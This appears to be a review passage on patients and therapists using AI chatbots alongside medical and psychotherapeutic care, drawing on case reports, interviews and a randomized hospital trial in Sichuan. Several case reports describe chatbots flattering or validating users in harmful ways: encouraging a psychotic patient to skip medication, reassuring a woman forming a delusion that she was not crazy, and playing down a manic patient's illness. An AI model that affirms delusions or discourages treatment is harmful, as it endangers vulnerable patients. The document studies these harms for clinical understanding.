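Nondisclosure had a clearer effect in a psychiatric case. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media contained coded messages guiding him on a mission. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed daily paliperidone, an antipsychotic. Six weeks later he had improved only a little. His parents had noticed that he was becoming more secretive and spent most evenings alone with a chatbot, but they did not know what was in the conversations.

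A peer-support worker, who helps patients by drawing on personal experience of mental illness, won his trust and learned about the chatbot. The man called it Noah and said that nobody else understood him. When he had worried about his medicine, the chatbot's replies had supported his belief that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses. The team had been treating him as if the drug was failing, but he was not taking all of it. They switched him to long-acting injections with his and his parents' agreement. Over about three months his delusions weakened, and he began to complain that the chatbot had misled him.

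The team needed to know about the missed doses to change the prescription, but the man could have disclosed those without mentioning Noah. Knowing about the chatbot helped with the rest of the treatment. The team avoided arguing over whether it was right, talked with him about what it meant to him, and agreed on limits to his use of it.

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas accept that he may have skipped doses for other reasons, such as not believing that he was ill. They also call their account a "scenario" and a "vignette", so it may not follow one real patient exactly. Even if it does, earlier disclosure might not have shortened his illness. He thought that all chemicals were poisons, so he could have refused the injections at week two, before he trusted anyone on the team.

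### When the conversation is the evidence

In the cases of bromide poisoning and double vision, the doctors could manage without seeing the conversation because they needed to know only the substance or the symptom. Kahlon and colleagues argue that in psychosis, the patient's messages may themselves be evidence.

A clinician learns much less from knowing only that a patient uses a chatbot. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of a US medical centre for people with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI. Of the 73 patients they identified, 17 had used it for purposes unrelated to their illness, such as looking up recipes. A psychiatrist who records only "uses ChatGPT" cannot tell these patients from those whose delusions are growing as they use it.

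*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) draws on the chat logs of a 26-year-old woman who worked in medicine and had never been psychotic before. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking ChatGPT whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She gave it details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". Its early replies included warnings that it could not replace him, but later ones listed traces of him online, described tools for "digital resurrection" and, as her conviction grew, assured her that she was not crazy. Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother.

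After reading the logs, Pierre and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had helped her delusion to form. Without the logs, her doctors could have assumed that it merely featured in the delusion, as radio and television have in other people's. Her diagnosis remained "unspecified psychosis" even after they read the logs, with bipolar disorder still to be ruled out. The logs also did not show that the chatbot caused her illness. She had lost a great deal of sleep, was taking a prescribed stimulant and described herself as prone to magical thinking. She relapsed three months later, after her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and she had again slept badly. This time the delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, although she was still using it heavily.

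A chat log can also give doctors a longer patient history. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital after a week of sleeplessness, confusion and bizarre behaviour. They had confiscated her phone and found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months. Some of the replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. Doctors later diagnosed bipolar disorder, and she had several other risk factors, including a family history of mood disorders and a probable viral infection. Still, the messages showed her doctors what had occupied her for weeks before she became obviously ill, which she could hardly have told them herself while confused.

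Psychiatrists may still need the patient's help to understand a chat log. Kahlon and colleagues summarise the case of a 33-year-old man with schizophrenia, stable on paliperidone, who asked ChatGPT for ordinary advice about safety at home. He came to read its generic replies as warnings meant for him, stopped his medication and relapsed. A psychiatrist who read only the replies might have found nothing wrong with them, and would have needed him to explain what he took them to mean.

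Logs are also easy to lose. The safety plan for the 19-year-old whose chatbot was called Noah included deleting his chat history. This may have helped him break away from the chatbot, but it would have removed material that his next psychiatrist might want to read.

### Patients who told their doctors about the AI

One hospital team learned of a patient's AI use early enough to act on it. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who had taken psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol and then slept about five hours in six nights. In the emergency department, he told staff that ChatGPT had affirmed his spiritual awakening. When he refused the antipsychotic olanzapine, he gave the chatbot's advice as one reason.

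The staff therefore knew why he was refusing treatment in time to respond. They detained him under mental health law because he lacked the capacity to consent to admission, explained the limits of AI health advice and wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. After admission he accepted olanzapine. A transcript he provided showed that he had probably kept consulting ChatGPT in the emergency department. He had asked what mania was and why he was in hospital, and the replies had played down the possibility that he was ill. Other replies were more sensible, such as advice to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan.

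He improved over two weeks, but Shah and Morrin can't say how much the ban on ChatGPT contributed, because he was also sleeping again and had stopped taking drugs, which they consider the likelier cause of the episode. They could not see his other chats, so they do not know whether he had instructed the chatbot in one of them to be so supportive.

In the case that most strongly supports disclosure, the chatbot was right. *LLM-supported self-diagnosis and self-treatment of familial Mediterranean fever* (Pauz, Kremer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 34-year-old man who had suffered attacks of fever and severe stomach pain since early childhood, which years of scans and other tests had not explained. In June 2025 he described his history to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, adding details over several turns. Once he mentioned that each attack ended completely after about four days, the chatbot's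 leading suggestion became familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited inflammatory disease.

He then ordered a genetic test himself, got the drug colchicine from a pharmacy in Egypt and began taking it without seeing a specialist. The attacks stopped, but his liver enzymes rose. He paused the drug while his primary care doctor monitored him, and later resumed it at half the dose. When he reached a specialist clinic in February 2026, the doctors confirmed the diagnosis from his symptoms, ancestry, family history, genetic result and response to colchicine.

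Two of those five pieces of evidence existed only because he had acted on his own, and the specialists could use them because he told them what he had done. A doctor who did not know about the colchicine would have seen a man whose liver results and sudden freedom from lifelong attacks were both unexplained. The specialists also had the full conversation, which helped them reconstruct how he had reached the idea, but the diagnosis did not depend on it.

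The case also casts doubt on one remedy for bad advice, prompting users to consult a professional. An OpenAI spokesperson said after the bromide case became public that the company trained its products to do this, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. DeepSeek had repeatedly recommended a specialist but had also given doses. Pauz and colleagues suspect that general advice to see a doctor does little when it comes with a confident diagnosis and instructions that a patient can follow alone.

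### Why the number of cases is not a rate

Few cases of psychosis linked to chatbots have been published. Kahlon and colleagues report that a 2026 review in the journal *Psychiatric Services* collected 26 apparent instances of psychosis and two of depression and suicide amid heavy chatbot use. The reference they give for these figures is to a different paper, so the figures need checking against the review itself. Even if they are correct, they can't show how often such episodes occur, because doctors write up striking cases and have no reason to report on a patient who consults a chatbot, doesn't mention it and recovers as expected.

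Press reports are harder to interpret. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events*, a scoping review of news coverage, found at least three suicides or suicide attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed that a chatbot had contributed. It cautions that journalists' accounts are not verified clinical data. Pierre and colleagues add that reporters may miss an earlier illness, drug use or lack of sleep that a careful clinical history would reveal.

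In the medical records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care, Bergson and colleagues found 28 patients, or about one in 7,700, whose notes described chatbot use that worsened psychosis. The chatbot appeared to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28, and to have set off new symptoms in only three who were previously healthy. For 17 of the 28, it was a first psychotic episode. This may be because people are most vulnerable early in the illness, or because clinicians ask more questions when they first meet a patient.

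The true number could be much higher, because the search could find only cases in which a patient or relative had mentioned AI use and a clinician had written it down. It would have missed a patient like the 19-year-old if the peer-support worker had not learned about Noah, because his clinicians would have recorded only that a drug did not work.

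## Interviews, diaries and practitioners' accounts of AI beside medical care and therapy

Case reports mostly describe patients for whom something went wrong. To find out how people use AI during ordinary care, researchers have asked patients to keep diaries or give long interviews, and therapists have begun to write about what their clients tell them. These accounts cover too few people to show how common a behaviour is, but they are better at showing how a patient ends up not mentioning something, often without having decided to hide it.

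### Before, during and after an appointment

The most detailed record comes from the Chinese diary study *More than Decision Support*. The researchers recruited 42 people through social media and online communities. Seven dropped out, and the researchers excluded ten more whose entries were too short or off topic. Twenty-one of the remaining 25 were women, and the group's average age was 25. After keeping diaries for four weeks, the participants gave interviews of 30 to 90 minutes.

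These patients made 109 entries that included a clinician, and 80 of those (73%) also included AI. The researchers paid $1.50 for each entry about a consultation and nothing for a day without one, which may have inflated the number of entries about AI alone (478). Payment is less likely to explain the 80 entries that included both, since patients would have been paid for reporting the clinician alone.

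Patients used chatbots before appointments to decide whether to go and what to ask. A woman with an inflamed ear went to hospital at once after two chatbots stressed the risks, and another patient arrived with three questions about a dental crown. For *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 adults at an oncology clinic in Türkiye who had been diagnosed within the previous six months. Patients there could see their test results online before a doctor explained them, and several gave the reports to a chatbot. One woman learned that she had cancer by uploading her biopsy report, and only then made an appointment with her doctor. Another was so frightened by what she read that she did not sleep. She stopped asking ChatGPT about illness after her doctor reassured her.

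Some patients used AI during treatment to weigh up what a doctor proposed. In the Chinese study, a woman with thyroid cancer asked a chatbot to compare three operations. Another woman had a disease of the uterus, and her doctor told her she had to book surgery that day or lose the bed. She wanted to think it over and discuss it with the chatbot and her family first.

After appointments, patients used chatbots to fill in details that the doctor had left out. A woman with kidney stones said doctors "mainly give you a general direction", which her chatbot turned into things to do each day. In the Turkish study, a woman having chemotherapy asked AI whether her headaches and diarrhoea were normal because she did not want to keep disturbing her physician. She was being considerate, and probably did not think she was keeping anything from him. But diarrhoea during chemotherapy is sometimes dangerous,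 and an oncologist who doesn't hear about it can't adjust the treatment.

### Checking the doctor against the chatbot

Patients in both studies compared what AI told them with what their doctor said. A Turkish woman with breast cancer began to trust AI more after several appointments at which her doctor said much the same, although she still trusted her doctor more than AI. In the Chinese study, patients also took a doctor's diagnosis back to the chatbot. If the two agreed, patients followed the doctor with more confidence. If not, they weighed one answer against the other, and sometimes challenged the doctor or asked a second chatbot.

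The doctor may not notice that a patient has consulted a chatbot. A patient who asks "Could it be anything else?" might be curious, or a chatbot might have given her a different diagnosis. If she has already told the chatbot what the doctor thinks, its agreement with the doctor is weaker evidence than it looks, because chatbots tend to go along with their users.

The comparison sometimes showed what an examination adds. A woman in the Chinese study who felt dizzy after surgery got a list of possible causes from a chatbot, including anaemia, but couldn't tell whether any applied to her. Her doctor attributed the dizziness to weakness after the operation and a drop in blood pressure when she stood, and advised her to sit for three minutes before getting up.

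Alemdar and colleagues conclude that checking AI against doctors made the doctors' importance clearer to patients. Their participants seem to have felt this, but the researchers recruited all of them at an oncology clinic, where they had come for treatment or follow-up, so the study would have missed anyone who trusted a chatbot enough to stay away.

### What patients leave out

Some of the Turkish patients told their doctors about the AI, while others passed on the information without saying where it came from. They feared that the doctor would reject or belittle them, or would see it as disrespect for medical expertise. The main reasons in the Polish survey were similar.

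When one man with stomach cancer showed his doctor a printed answer from the chatbot, the doctor threw the paper down in front of him and said that ChatGPT should examine him instead. Another man's doctor reacted well and said that he used such tools himself when he needed to. Two anecdotes can't show which reaction is more typical, but a patient who has had the first will probably be more careful about telling the next doctor.

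Alemdar and colleagues call this a "paradox of non-sharing", since a survey found that 77.5% of Turkish medical oncologists used large language models in their work. It is less of a paradox than it seems, because patients can't know that their doctor uses these models unless the doctor says so, and a doctor who trusts herself with ChatGPT may not trust her patients with it. Alemdar and colleagues also worry that doctors will find it harder to correct mistakes if they don't know where a patient's idea came from. But if the patient mentions the idea, knowing its source would mainly help the doctor guess what else the patient might have read.

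To recruit participants, an oncologist on the team asked 27 eligible patients whether they had used a chatbot since their diagnosis, and 20 said they had. So most of these patients were willing to tell a doctor when asked, at least for research, though some of the other seven may have used one without saying so. The same oncologist conducted the interviews, which averaged only 26 minutes, and he was treating some of the participants. Participants may have held back criticism of doctors, or not admitted everything they had kept from their own doctors.

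The Chinese diaries show that taking an embarrassing subject to a chatbot can have opposite results. One woman asked a chatbot sensitive gynaecological questions to avoid feeling judged by doctors. Another, aged 21, had avoided a gynaecological check because she feared that people would assume she had been reckless, but talking to a chatbot encouraged her and she went. The diaries did not measure whether patients told their doctors about AI.

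### A second adviser in therapy

A doctor usually needs particular facts from a patient, and it matters little whether the patient has already discussed them with someone else. In therapy, talking to the therapist is part of the treatment. A client who takes a painful subject to a chatbot may get sensible advice but still miss the experience of telling another person who doesn't turn away. The therapeutic alliance may also suffer if the client is following a second plan the therapist doesn't know about.

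For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK for about an hour each. All reported a diagnosis such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. Sixteen used AI for support at least once a day, and all had been in therapy, so they could compare the two. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and excluded people with conditions such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, who appear in many of the psychosis cases.

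Some clients use a chatbot to prepare for therapy or to think about it afterwards. A 23-year-old man in the UK study used ChatGPT to help him process what his therapist had said. Steve Siddals, a researcher who interviewed people using AI for mental health, described similar habits in a 2025 article in the journal of the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy. One of his participants used AI for small matters between sessions so that he could discuss more important ones with his therapist. This seems a good use of expensive time, though clients can misjudge what is small. A therapist might notice, for example, that the same "small" argument with a colleague comes up every week.

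Reassurance between sessions is more of a problem. Siddals's participants liked being able to return to the same subjects as often as they needed without having to show progress or be a "good client". This may be harmless and kind for someone who is grieving. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, however, reassurance briefly relieves anxiety but tends to keep it going, so therapists often ask clients to put up with the doubt. If a client agrees to stop asking his wife whether he locked the door but asks a chatbot 20 times a day instead, his therapist will see that the exercise isn't working and may change it without knowing why it failed. Purohit and Heuer also worry that endlessly dissecting anxious thoughts with a chatbot may entangle people further in them.

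Clients can also compare their therapist with a chatbot. One man in the UK study called his former therapist a "cold fish" who listened and gave advice but, unlike ChatGPT, never seemed friendly. She may have been a poor therapist, or deliberately reserved, as some therapists are. In Santa Clara University's *Can AI Really Care?*, the clinical psychologist Xiaochen Luo says that people idealise ChatGPT as combining the best of a therapist and the best of a machine. Few therapists could match that at the end of a working day. But the comparison need not hurt the therapist. One of Siddals's participants noted that his AI "therapist" usually agreed with his human one, which could have made him trust both more.

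Consultation is most clearly hidden when clients raise a subject only with the chatbot. The 23-year-old said that when he started therapy he "actively withheld information" from his therapist, and that he felt freer with ChatGPT because it would not judge him. Another man was too embarrassed to raise sexual anxiety with a counsellor or doctor but could discuss it with Microsoft's Copilot. In the Michigan Public report, Wright of the American Psychological Association gives the example of a client who turns to a chatbot to avoid difficult conversations with a spouse. A therapist who knows this can help the client have those conversations. The psychiatrist Tom Insel adds that asking clients about AI can bring up things they would not have volunteered, which supports the advice in *JAMA Psychiatry* that therapists ask.

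Purohit and Heuer find it surprising that people tell a chatbot things they keep from a therapist, since the law requires therapists to keep such things confidential. They infer that many people do not know their rights. A simpler explanation is that these clients feared what the therapist would think of them, which confidentiality doesn't prevent, and were not worried about leaks.

Some participants wanted more openness. A 62-year-old woman said it would help if ChatGPT could tell her therapist what she was really thinking, because the therapist would know sooner how she felt. Another participant liked the idea of a professional recommending AI and reviewing the conversations. The man who used Copilot had told his counsellor about it, and she "wasn't very happy". He explained that Copilot had helped when he had nobody else, and that he was still going to counselling and taking his medication.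 Purohit and Heuer attribute a few quotations to different participants in different parts of the paper, so the interviews are more reliable as evidence of the range of experiences than of any one person's story.

### What therapists notice

Therapists' accounts vary a good deal. In *A Therapist's Thoughts on AI Therapy*, Effland says her clients use AI for support "A LOT" and that it can be a great resource with guardrails. She suggests helping clients set up a workspace for the skills they are learning, writing prompts with them during sessions, and asking when the chatbot stopped being useful. In the BACP article, the trauma therapist Katja Baghai-Ravary, who uses AI in some sessions, encourages colleagues to try it on their own problems.

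Cohen, who runs a therapy practice, writes in Psychiatric Times' *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (2026) that she often hears clients say they told ChatGPT about something and then repeat its reply. She finds it helpful when they use it to organise their thoughts before a session, find words for a feeling or practise a difficult conversation. But she thinks they should not use it to diagnose themselves or seek reassurance from it whenever they feel uncomfortable. She also expects some clients to want therapy to be more like a chatbot, with fast answers and constant validation.

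In *You, Your Therapist, and ChatGPT*, Piatakhina Giré describes how a client's use of a chatbot can affect the therapist. Her client Arina, a musician who could afford only one session a week, explored her mind with ChatGPT late at night and showed Piatakhina Giré the conversations on screen. Piatakhina Giré felt awe at how clear they were, and discomfort because her own work was slower and more tentative. Discussing the conversations was often productive, but she had to resist accepting the chatbot's account, which made a client's feelings seem neater than they were. If Arina had hidden the conversations, Piatakhina Giré might have heard the same account from her and thought it was Arina's own.

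Another of her clients, Lucy, was ashamed of her writing and had started a novel with ChatGPT's help. When she joined a writing group, the shame came back. She left the group, finished the book with ChatGPT and cancelled several therapy sessions. Piatakhina Giré thinks Lucy should have brought her feelings to therapy when she left the group, but they could discuss it only after Lucy returned to therapy. Lucy had not told ChatGPT about the shame either. ChatGPT let her keep writing without facing other people. She might have avoided the group and her therapist even without ChatGPT, and the only account available is Piatakhina Giré's.

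All these therapists are describing clients who told them they used AI. A therapist who welcomes AI will probably hear about it often and conclude that clients are open about it, while one who disapproves may hear little and conclude that hardly anyone uses it. Two of Siddals's participants said their therapists had seemed uncomfortable or confused when they mentioned using AI. Clients who notice this may not mention it again, and their therapist would have no way of knowing they were still using it.

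### Therapists who use ChatGPT in secret

Piatakhina Giré ends her essay by telling readers that she used ChatGPT to edit it. Other therapists have been less open with their clients. Al-Sibai's *Patients Furious at Therapists Secretly Using AI* summarises a September 2025 MIT Technology Review article by Laurie Clarke about therapists who secretly use ChatGPT. A client called Declan discovered during a session that his therapist was putting what he said into ChatGPT, and he played along. According to The Blaze's *Therapists getting caught using AI*, Declan remarked that his thinking might be "too black and white", and the therapist replied "Exactly". Declan said he was sure it had been the therapist's "dream session".

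Clarke became suspicious of her own therapist after receiving an unusually long, polished and validating email that replied to each of her points and had text in a different font. She described feeling disappointment and mistrust. Briefly's *AI in the Therapy Room* summarises a clinician's column about a woman called Dina, who found that her new therapist was using AI to conduct parts of their sessions. Dina was terrified that her health information was now "out on the internet", wondered why the therapist couldn't manage without AI, and ended the therapy.

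These stories don't show how clients usually react or how often therapists use AI this way. Some clients never find out, and those who find out and don't mind are unlikely to be written about. Particle News' *Psychologists' AI Use Jumps Even as Safety Concerns Rise* reports that 56% of psychologists in a survey of 1,700 had used AI tools in the past year, up from 29% in 2024. Most of this was office work such as drafting emails and summarising notes, and only 8% used AI to support diagnosis. Psychiatrists seem more cautious. In the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members About AI Use in Practice*, conducted in early 2026, most of the more than 2,000 respondents did not use AI in their practice, and the most common use was taking clinical notes (26%). None of these figures shows how many told their patients. It is also unclear whether "drafting emails" meant rescheduling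 appointments or answering clients in distress, where not disclosing AI use would be more serious.

BACP cites an experiment in which messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but labelling them as AI reduced the effect. Therapists may therefore be tempted not to disclose their use of AI, on the grounds that an unlabelled message helps the client more. That extra comfort would depend on the client wrongly believing that the therapist wrote the message, and a client who later learned the truth might start to doubt the therapist's earlier messages as well.

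In a representative Pew Research Center survey, 72% of people said they want to know when providers use AI in their care. This is much stronger evidence of public opinion than the accounts of a few angry clients. But the survey covered healthcare in general, where AI might be reading an X-ray or taking notes, so it doesn't show how people would feel about a therapist who used ChatGPT to tidy up an email.

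### Why the professional has the stronger duty to tell

Hiding ChatGPT use is easier to excuse in a client than in a therapist. A client who describes her marriage to a chatbot is sharing her own secrets, but her therapist has a duty to keep the same details confidential. Even if he leaves out her name, the story may be distinctive enough to identify her.

The client has also agreed to treatment by a particular person, and that agreement means less if she doesn't know who or what is helping to provide it. According to a summary by Videra Health (2025), which sells software to healthcare providers, American Psychological Association guidance requires psychologists to tell patients when and how AI tools are involved in their care. The client hasn't made the therapist a similar promise about where she gets her ideas.

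Whether the client or the therapist hides their use of AI, the client usually bears most of the harm. Her treatment may suffer either way, but when the therapist hides it, her privacy is also at risk, and she can't protect herself from something she doesn't know about. The therapist is trained and paid to judge whether the chatbot's suggestions are any good, and must answer for the result. A model has "nothing at stake in what happens next", according to Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy guidance from a work group set up in 2026. Clients still have good reasons to tell their therapists, and sometimes other people depend on it, for example when an untreated illness could endanger a child. But in most cases a client who says nothing is making a poor choice about her own care, whereas a therapist who does so may be breaking an obligation to the client.

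For *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship* (2025), Weir, Stroud and colleagues interviewed 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors in one US health system about hypothetical AI tools, such as one that helps to choose a drug and a chatbot that provides cognitive behavioural therapy. The physicians thought that being open with patients about AI was important for trust, but they wanted to choose when and how to tell each patient, depending on the relationship and the patient's condition. Some said they might avoid the words "artificial intelligence" with a patient who had a history of paranoia.

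Choosing gentler words is reasonable, and a doctor need not tell patients that a computer corrected her spelling. Saying nothing is harder to justify when a tool receives what the patient said or influences the treatment. A patient's paranoia is a poor reason for silence, because if he already suspects that others secretly pass on what he says, discovering the tool would confirm his suspicion.

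## Experiments on patients who consult AI before a visit

Interviews and diaries can show what patients did after consulting a chatbot, but not what they would have done without one. People who choose to ask ChatGPT about their symptoms may already be more worried, or more sceptical of doctors, than people who don't. Researchers can avoid this problem by offering a chatbot to some patients at random and comparing them with the rest. *Directional AI Advice*, by Chen, Li, Meng, Qiu and Yang, reports the first large experiment of this kind, which covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a public hospital in Sichuan, in south-west China.

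### A chatbot link for half the patients

Patients in China book directly with specialists and usually have no family doctor to explain things between visits. Visits at this hospital averaged about nine minutes. The patients were 45 years old on average and 44% were farmers, so Chen and colleagues expected few of them to already use AI.

The team registered its plan as *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (2025) on 20 May and ran the experiment from 2 June to 3 July. It first randomly assigned 117 of the hospital's 179 outpatient doctors to an "exposed" group and the other 62 to an "unexposed" group. Then, each time someone booked online with an exposed doctor, a computer gave them a 50% chance of receiving a personal link to a medical chatbot. Patients of unexposed doctors never received one. The link arrived right after booking, about a day before the visit on average, and the hospital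 sent a separate message encouraging patients to use it. The doctors did not know about the experiment.

The second layer lets the researchers compare patients with and without the link who saw the same doctor, so differences between doctors can't explain the result. The first layer lets them check whether doctors who met many AI-prepared patients started to treat everyone differently, by comparing those doctors' patients who had no link with the patients of unexposed doctors. Such a change would have affected patients without the link too, so the same-doctor comparison would have missed part of the effect.

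Patients kept 11,666 of the 12,498 appointments they booked with exposed doctors, 5,828 with the link and 5,838 without. Those with the link were no more likely to miss the appointment. This is reassuring because some AI users in the Gallup survey had skipped seeing a provider. However, people who have just booked an appointment are probably less inclined to skip a visit.

Patients followed the link and used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits (17.1%). Younger patients, men, people in formal employment and first-time visitors were more likely to use it.

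### Advice that leaned towards tests

Chen and colleagues call AI advice "directional" when it leans consistently one way, partly because of choices made by the people who build or regulate the system. They looked for this in 1,192 exchanges, each consisting of a patient's message and the chatbot's reply. Two-thirds of the messages described symptoms and asked what was wrong. Patients mentioned ordinary medication in only 11.4% of their messages and tests in 8.5%, but the chatbot mentioned each in more than half of its replies.

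The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each reply recommended the test or treatment and whether it added a caution, such as a warning about side effects or about taking a drug without medical advice.

| Topic | Replies that mentioned it | Recommended, no caution | Recommended with caution | Caution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 58.2% | 94.5% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
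| General medication | 58.9% | 19.1% | 44.2% | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Antibiotics | 18.2% | 7.8% | 13.4% | 74.2% | 4.6% |
| Traditional Chinese Medicine | 11.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 87.0% | 5.3% |

The last four columns show percentages of the replies that mentioned each topic. The chatbot added a caution to 69.7% of its mentions of general medication but only 3.3% of its mentions of tests. It recommended general medication in 63% of mentions, usually with a warning. It was much less favorable toward antibiotics and Traditional Chinese Medicine.

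The coding rules probably make the contrast look somewhat larger than it was. A reply that listed tests and what they were for counted as recommending them, even if it said to have them only if a fever lasted more than three days. A reply telling the patient to ask a doctor whether to take a drug did not count as recommending the drug, and one saying a drug was unnecessary counted as a caution. But the gap between 69.7% and 3.3% is too wide for these rules to explain fully.

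To check whether other models had the same tendency, Chen and colleagues sent 957 of the patients' opening messages to six of them: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.5-plus. They ran each model twice, telling it once to act as a hospital's pre-visit assistant and once as a medical assistant that the patient was consulting directly. When the models mentioned tests, they recommended them without caution 92% to 99% of the time. For medication, the share ranged from 10% to 56%, and the hospital chatbot's share was closest to GPT-5.5's.

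They attribute the lean to developers' fear of liability. A developer could be sued if someone took a drug on its model's advice and came to harm, whereas the patient and the health system pay for an unnecessary blood test. They argue that the models' caution about medication would not vary so much between models if it simply reflected medical evidence.

The variation shows that the models can't all be equally well judged, but not which of them is too cautious. Part of it comes from the coding, because GPT-4o often wrote that "the doctor may prescribe" something, and this was counted as an unqualified recommendation. Advice can also be right to treat drugs and tests differently before a visit, because a patient can take leftover antibiotics that evening but usually has to see a doctor to get a scan, and the doctor can still decide against it.

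Chatbots can also be quick to prescribe drugs. *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot in 384 consultations with simulated patients who had asthma or unstable angina, a dangerous form of chest pain. According to UNSW (2025), the Australian university where some of the team work, the chatbot prescribed a correct medicine in 94.3% of cases, but also prescribed inappropriate ones in 57.8% and ordered unnecessary laboratory tests in 91.9%. The frequent testing matches the Sichuan findings but the frequent prescribing does not, perhaps because ERNIE Bot's task was to manage the illness rather than to prepare someone for an appointment.

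If most chatbots tend to suggest tests, doctors have a reason to ask where a patient's idea came from. Suppose a patient with a cough asks for a chest X-ray. If she asks because her brother recently had pneumonia that began the same way, the doctor may learn something about her exposure or her fears. If a chatbot suggested the X-ray, the doctor learns very little, because the chatbot would have suggested some test to almost anyone who described a cough.

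### Fewer prescriptions and more tests

Patients' treatment shifted in the same direction as the advice. The link lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from an average of 87%, and raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from an average of 23%. These are intention-to-treat effects, which average over everyone who received the link, including the 83% who never used it.

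The link did not detectably change total spending. Chen and colleagues estimate that patients with the link spent about 7 yuan less on medicines and 6 yuan more on tests, though the increase for tests could easily be due to chance. The estimated change in the total was less than 1 yuan on an average bill of 206 yuan, with a margin of error of about 14 yuan either way, so the link could still have raised or lowered the average bill by up to 7%.

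It is unclear whether patients were better off. Chinese hospitals have long prescribed too many antibiotics, so some of the lost prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but some patients may have gone without a drug they needed. Patients with the link were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. This result is statistically weak, and it is no longer significant under a stricter calculation that allows for similarities among patients of the same doctor. Patients may also have returned less often because they felt less need to, or because they had less faith in the hospital.

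Patients without the link got much the same treatment whether their doctor was exposed or unexposed, and the difference between the two groups of doctors disappeared as soon as the experiment ended. The effect therefore seems to have come from what individual patients knew, asked for or refused. Some of it may have lasted. Patients who had received the link and came back between October and December were no less likely to get a prescription, but they were 1.6 points more likely to have a test. The testing result is also only marginally significant, and some of these patients may have moved on to other chatbots.

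### From the offer to the effect on users

Since only about one patient in six used the chatbot, the effect on those who did must have been much larger than 4.6 points, provided that the link did nothing to the rest. Of every 1,000 appointments with a link, patients used the chatbot before 171. If all 46 of the missing prescriptions belong to these 171 visits, then the chatbot prevented a prescription in 46 of 171 visits, or about 27%:

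effect on users = effect of the offer ÷ share who used it = 4.6 ÷ 0.171 ≈ 27 percentage points

Chen and colleagues get almost the same result from a regression that also accounts for the doctor and the patient's characteristics.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of the offer | Estimated effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −26.7 points |
| Traditional Chinese Medicine | 18% | −2.2 points | −12.9 points |
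| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 points | −8.9 points |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16.1 points |
| Return within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 points | −7.0 points |

The calculation needs several assumptions, most of which are well supported. The offer was random, and the two groups were similar in age, sex, occupation and other recorded characteristics. Only patients with a link could use the hospital's chatbot for that visit. Patients' conversations with it also do not seem to have affected other patients' treatment, since the exposed doctors treated their other patients as before.

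The remaining assumption, that receiving a link made no difference to people who didn't use it, is less secure. The hospital's message might have prompted someone to ask DeepSeek instead, or to think harder about what to tell the doctor. Even a small effect would matter because there were so many non-users. If the message alone had lowered prescribing among them by 1 point, they would account for about 0.8 of the 4.6 points, and the effect on users would be 22 points instead of 27.

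The estimate implies that using the chatbot cut prescribing by 27 percentage points, from about 87% of visits to 60%. That is a large effect given that more than 80% of the conversations consisted of one message and one reply. With the statistical margin of error, the reduction could be anywhere from about 19 to 34 points. The effect of offering the chatbot is the safer figure because it depends only on the randomisation.

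The larger figure also applies only to people who will use a chatbot when a hospital offers it. Those who did were younger than the other patients and more often employed. A 70-year-old farmer who ignored the link, for example, might have reacted differently from them if his daughter had typed in his symptoms.

### Doctors who welcomed patients' ideas

The chatbot couldn't prescribe drugs or order scans at this hospital, so it could influence treatment only through the patient, and only if the doctor took some notice. After the experiment, Chen and colleagues asked the doctors how helpful they found medical knowledge that patients had picked up elsewhere. Among doctors who answered "very helpful", the link reduced prescribing by about 10 points and increased testing by about 9. Among the others, it reduced prescribing by 3.5 points and barely affected testing.

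The obvious explanation is that open doctors listened. If a patient asks whether she needs the antibiotic, an open doctor may reconsider, while a stricter one may tell her to take it. The increase in tests appeared among doctors who welcomed well-informed patients. If doctors were ordering the tests defensively, because such patients seem more likely to complain when something goes wrong, one would expect the increase among doctors who feel challenged by them.

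The difference between doctors is clearer for tests than for prescriptions. Chen and colleagues write that the effects were largely absent among doctors who insisted on their authority, but their estimates imply that these doctors' prescribing still fell by about 3 points. Some patients may have refused a drug, which they can do regardless of what the doctor thinks of their reading.

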